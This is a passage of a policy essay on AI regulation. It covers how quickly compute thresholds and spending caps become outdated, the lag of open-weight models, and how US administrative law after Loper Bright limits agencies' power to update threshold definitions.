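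The cost of a particular ability can fall much faster than that. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold drop. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold.

The hypothetical attack on an encryption scheme took $80,000 of computing. If that price fell 13-fold a year, the attack would cost about $6,200 after one year, $470 after two and $36 after three. Soon after that, it would fit within a $20 monthly spending cap that was a good safeguard when the model was released. Hard hacking work may not get cheaper as quickly as exam questions do. Even so, a deployment test that relies on spending caps needs rechecking every few months, and so does a testing budget based on what a criminal could afford.

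These prices are for running a finished model. Thresholds based on training compute become outdated for other reasons. Ansari's paper on hardware reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, the largest models would grow from the EU's threshold to California's, which is ten times higher, in about 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer remarkable. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

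Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the figure Anthropic uses as an example in its policy, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. That is barely above the EU's present line and far below California's. Raising a line to exclude ordinary large models would therefore also exclude more of the small models that are capable. The encryption-breaking model, trained with 1.8 × 10^25 operations, would no longer fall under the EU's presumption if the Commission adopted the higher figure, though the Commission could still designate it individually.

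The lag between the best closed models and the best downloadable ones gives a rough idea of how long a regulator has before an ability spreads. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, using a different measure based on how long a task the models can complete. Mozilla promotes open models, but its estimate of the gap is longer than Raschka's 93 days. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less.

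All these figures come from general tests, so a particular dangerous skill could spread faster or slower. As a rough guide, though, a regulator who learns of a new ability in a closed model has a few months before someone can download a comparable model. After about a year, a comparable model may run on a home computer.

### Getting under the line

A developer can also build a highly capable model while staying below a training-compute threshold by distilling a larger model, or by letting a small one compute for longer at run time, as o1-mini does. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) also lists fine-tuning, reusing parts of existing models, and adding software that gives a modest model tools and a memory as ways to do this.

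Developers mostly do these things to save money rather than to avoid the law, so a clause against deliberate avoidance would miss most cases. It would also require the regulator to prove intent, which is the main weakness of the Texas AI law.

Adding run-time computing to the training total would not work well either, since it depends on how much each customer uses the model, which nobody knows in advance. It makes more sense to account for it in the capability test. A rule could require the developer to test each model with a stated, generous allowance of computing per task, and to repeat the test when that allowance becomes cheap. Models below the compute line would need testing too, and testing every small model would be expensive. Using a low line as a first screen would keep the number of tests manageable.

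### Who may move the line

The simplest way to set a threshold is to write a number into the statute. Everyone can read it, and a company has few grounds for challenging it in court, but only another statute can change it.

US export controls on supercomputers worked badly even though officials could adjust the threshold. As Bullock and colleagues recount, the government in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Commercially available computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. An agency that may change a training-compute threshold but may not replace training compute as the measure could end up in the same position.

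Letting an agency change the number is faster than legislating, but still slow. A federal agency normally has to publish its proposal, invite comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and wait another 30 to 60 days. The steps up to publication can take anywhere from several months to several years. A White House office also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months. An open model takes three or four months to catch up, so even a quick rulemaking would come too late.

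Agencies can skip some of these steps for good cause. In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Congress can also shorten the process in the statute or set a deadline. A shorter process loses some public comment, which often improves a rule, so it is best kept for cases where delay is dangerous.

A threshold defined relative to the frontier needs no updating, but models fall below it as the frontier advances. Suppose a law covered every model that matches what the best closed models could do 180 days earlier. On 3 December, Ergo would have been inside the class by three days. By 7 December it would have been outside, although nobody had changed the model. SB 1047's May 2024 version avoided this by comparing new models with those of a fixed year. But with a fixed year, the class eventually includes models that run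 on home computers, whose developers are much harder to find and supervise.

A designation power, like the European Commission's, lets officials add a single model without rewriting the rule. It is the best of these tools for a dangerous model that numerical thresholds miss. But developers cannot plan around a decision that nobody has made yet, and an official can use the power to punish a company the government dislikes.

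Gun makers can send a product to ATF for a ruling, as Sotomayor noted in *VanDerStok*, and an AI regulator could give developers some certainty by offering the same service. The risk is that the regulator may later change its position. ATF told the public for years that bump stocks were outside the machine-gun ban, then threatened to prosecute people who kept them. A favourable ruling should therefore bind the regulator for a stated period, or until the model or its deployment changes.

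Justice Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result in *VanDerStok*, worried that an honest business could have trouble telling which kits the law covers. He was less concerned about the rules on licensing, records and serial numbers, because the government must prove the seller knew the conduct was unlawful. The government has less to prove for background-check violations, which he thought could raise problems of fair notice. An AI law with a changing threshold could likewise reserve its heaviest fines for developers who knew they were covered, and give the rest a short period to comply.

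### Agencies after Chevron

For decades, when a federal statute was ambiguous, judges had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency that administered it. Lawyers called this Chevron deference, after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, two weeks after *Cargill*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

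Bullock and colleagues illustrate the change with electric motors. A federal energy-efficiency law covers "small electric motors", which the Department of Energy defined in 2010 as motors of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. A court found the statute ambiguous, deferred to the department and upheld the rule. Today a judge would probably ask whose definition fits the statute better, and the department could well lose. Terms such as "frontier model" or "high-impact capabilities" would be at least as open to dispute.

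Consistency still helps an agency. In *VanDerStok*, Gorsuch cited *Loper Bright* for the point that a long-held official view can be evidence of a law's meaning. The case also concerned unfinished frames (the frame is the part of a pistol that houses the firing mechanism), some of which ATF had treated as firearms for decades. In *Cargill*, ATF's earlier positions counted against it. This is awkward for an AI regulator, which will need to change its position as the technology changes.

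Congress can fix this by expressly telling the agency to define the term and update the definition. *Loper Bright* allows this. An agency that changes a figure under an express power does not have to persuade a judge that old words have acquired a new meaning, because the statute provides for the change.

It is difficult to decide how much power Congress should give an agency to update the definition. If Congress authorised the agency only to adjust the threshold number of training operations, the agency might be unable to switch to a test of ability later. If Congress authorised it to regulate whatever models it considered dangerous, a company could object that Congress had given away its power to legislate. Under the nondelegation doctrine, a statute has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times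 in 1935, but Justice Gorsuch argued for a stricter test in a 2019 dissent. A newer rule, the major questions doctrine, requires clear authority from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance, and rules on frontier AI may well fall into that category.

The statute should let the agency change both the threshold number and the measure it applies to, and should state the threshold's purpose. Congress could, for example, direct the agency to cover models that could materially help someone cause harm above the $1 billion floor, and let the agency choose the tests. The number in the statute should remain in force until the agency acts, so that a delay or a lawsuit does not leave the law without a threshold.

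### California's yearly review

SB 53 avoids these questions because only the legislature can change its definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider practicality and the thresholds in federal and international rules. The legislature receives the recommendations but does not have to follow them.

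This caution has some merit. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench bad policy while late ones leave the public exposed. On this view, the law's main purpose is to produce evidence for later decisions. Developers' published safety plans and incident reports should give the department information about models near the threshold that it could not have had in 2025.

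But the process would probably take a year, about four times as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag behind the closed frontier. If the department recommended a lower threshold this January, legislators would probably pass a bill by the autumn, and a California statute passed in the ordinary way takes effect the following January. The legislature could save most of that year and keep the power to overrule the department by letting the department's figure take effect after, say, 90 days unless lawmakers pass a bill to stop it.
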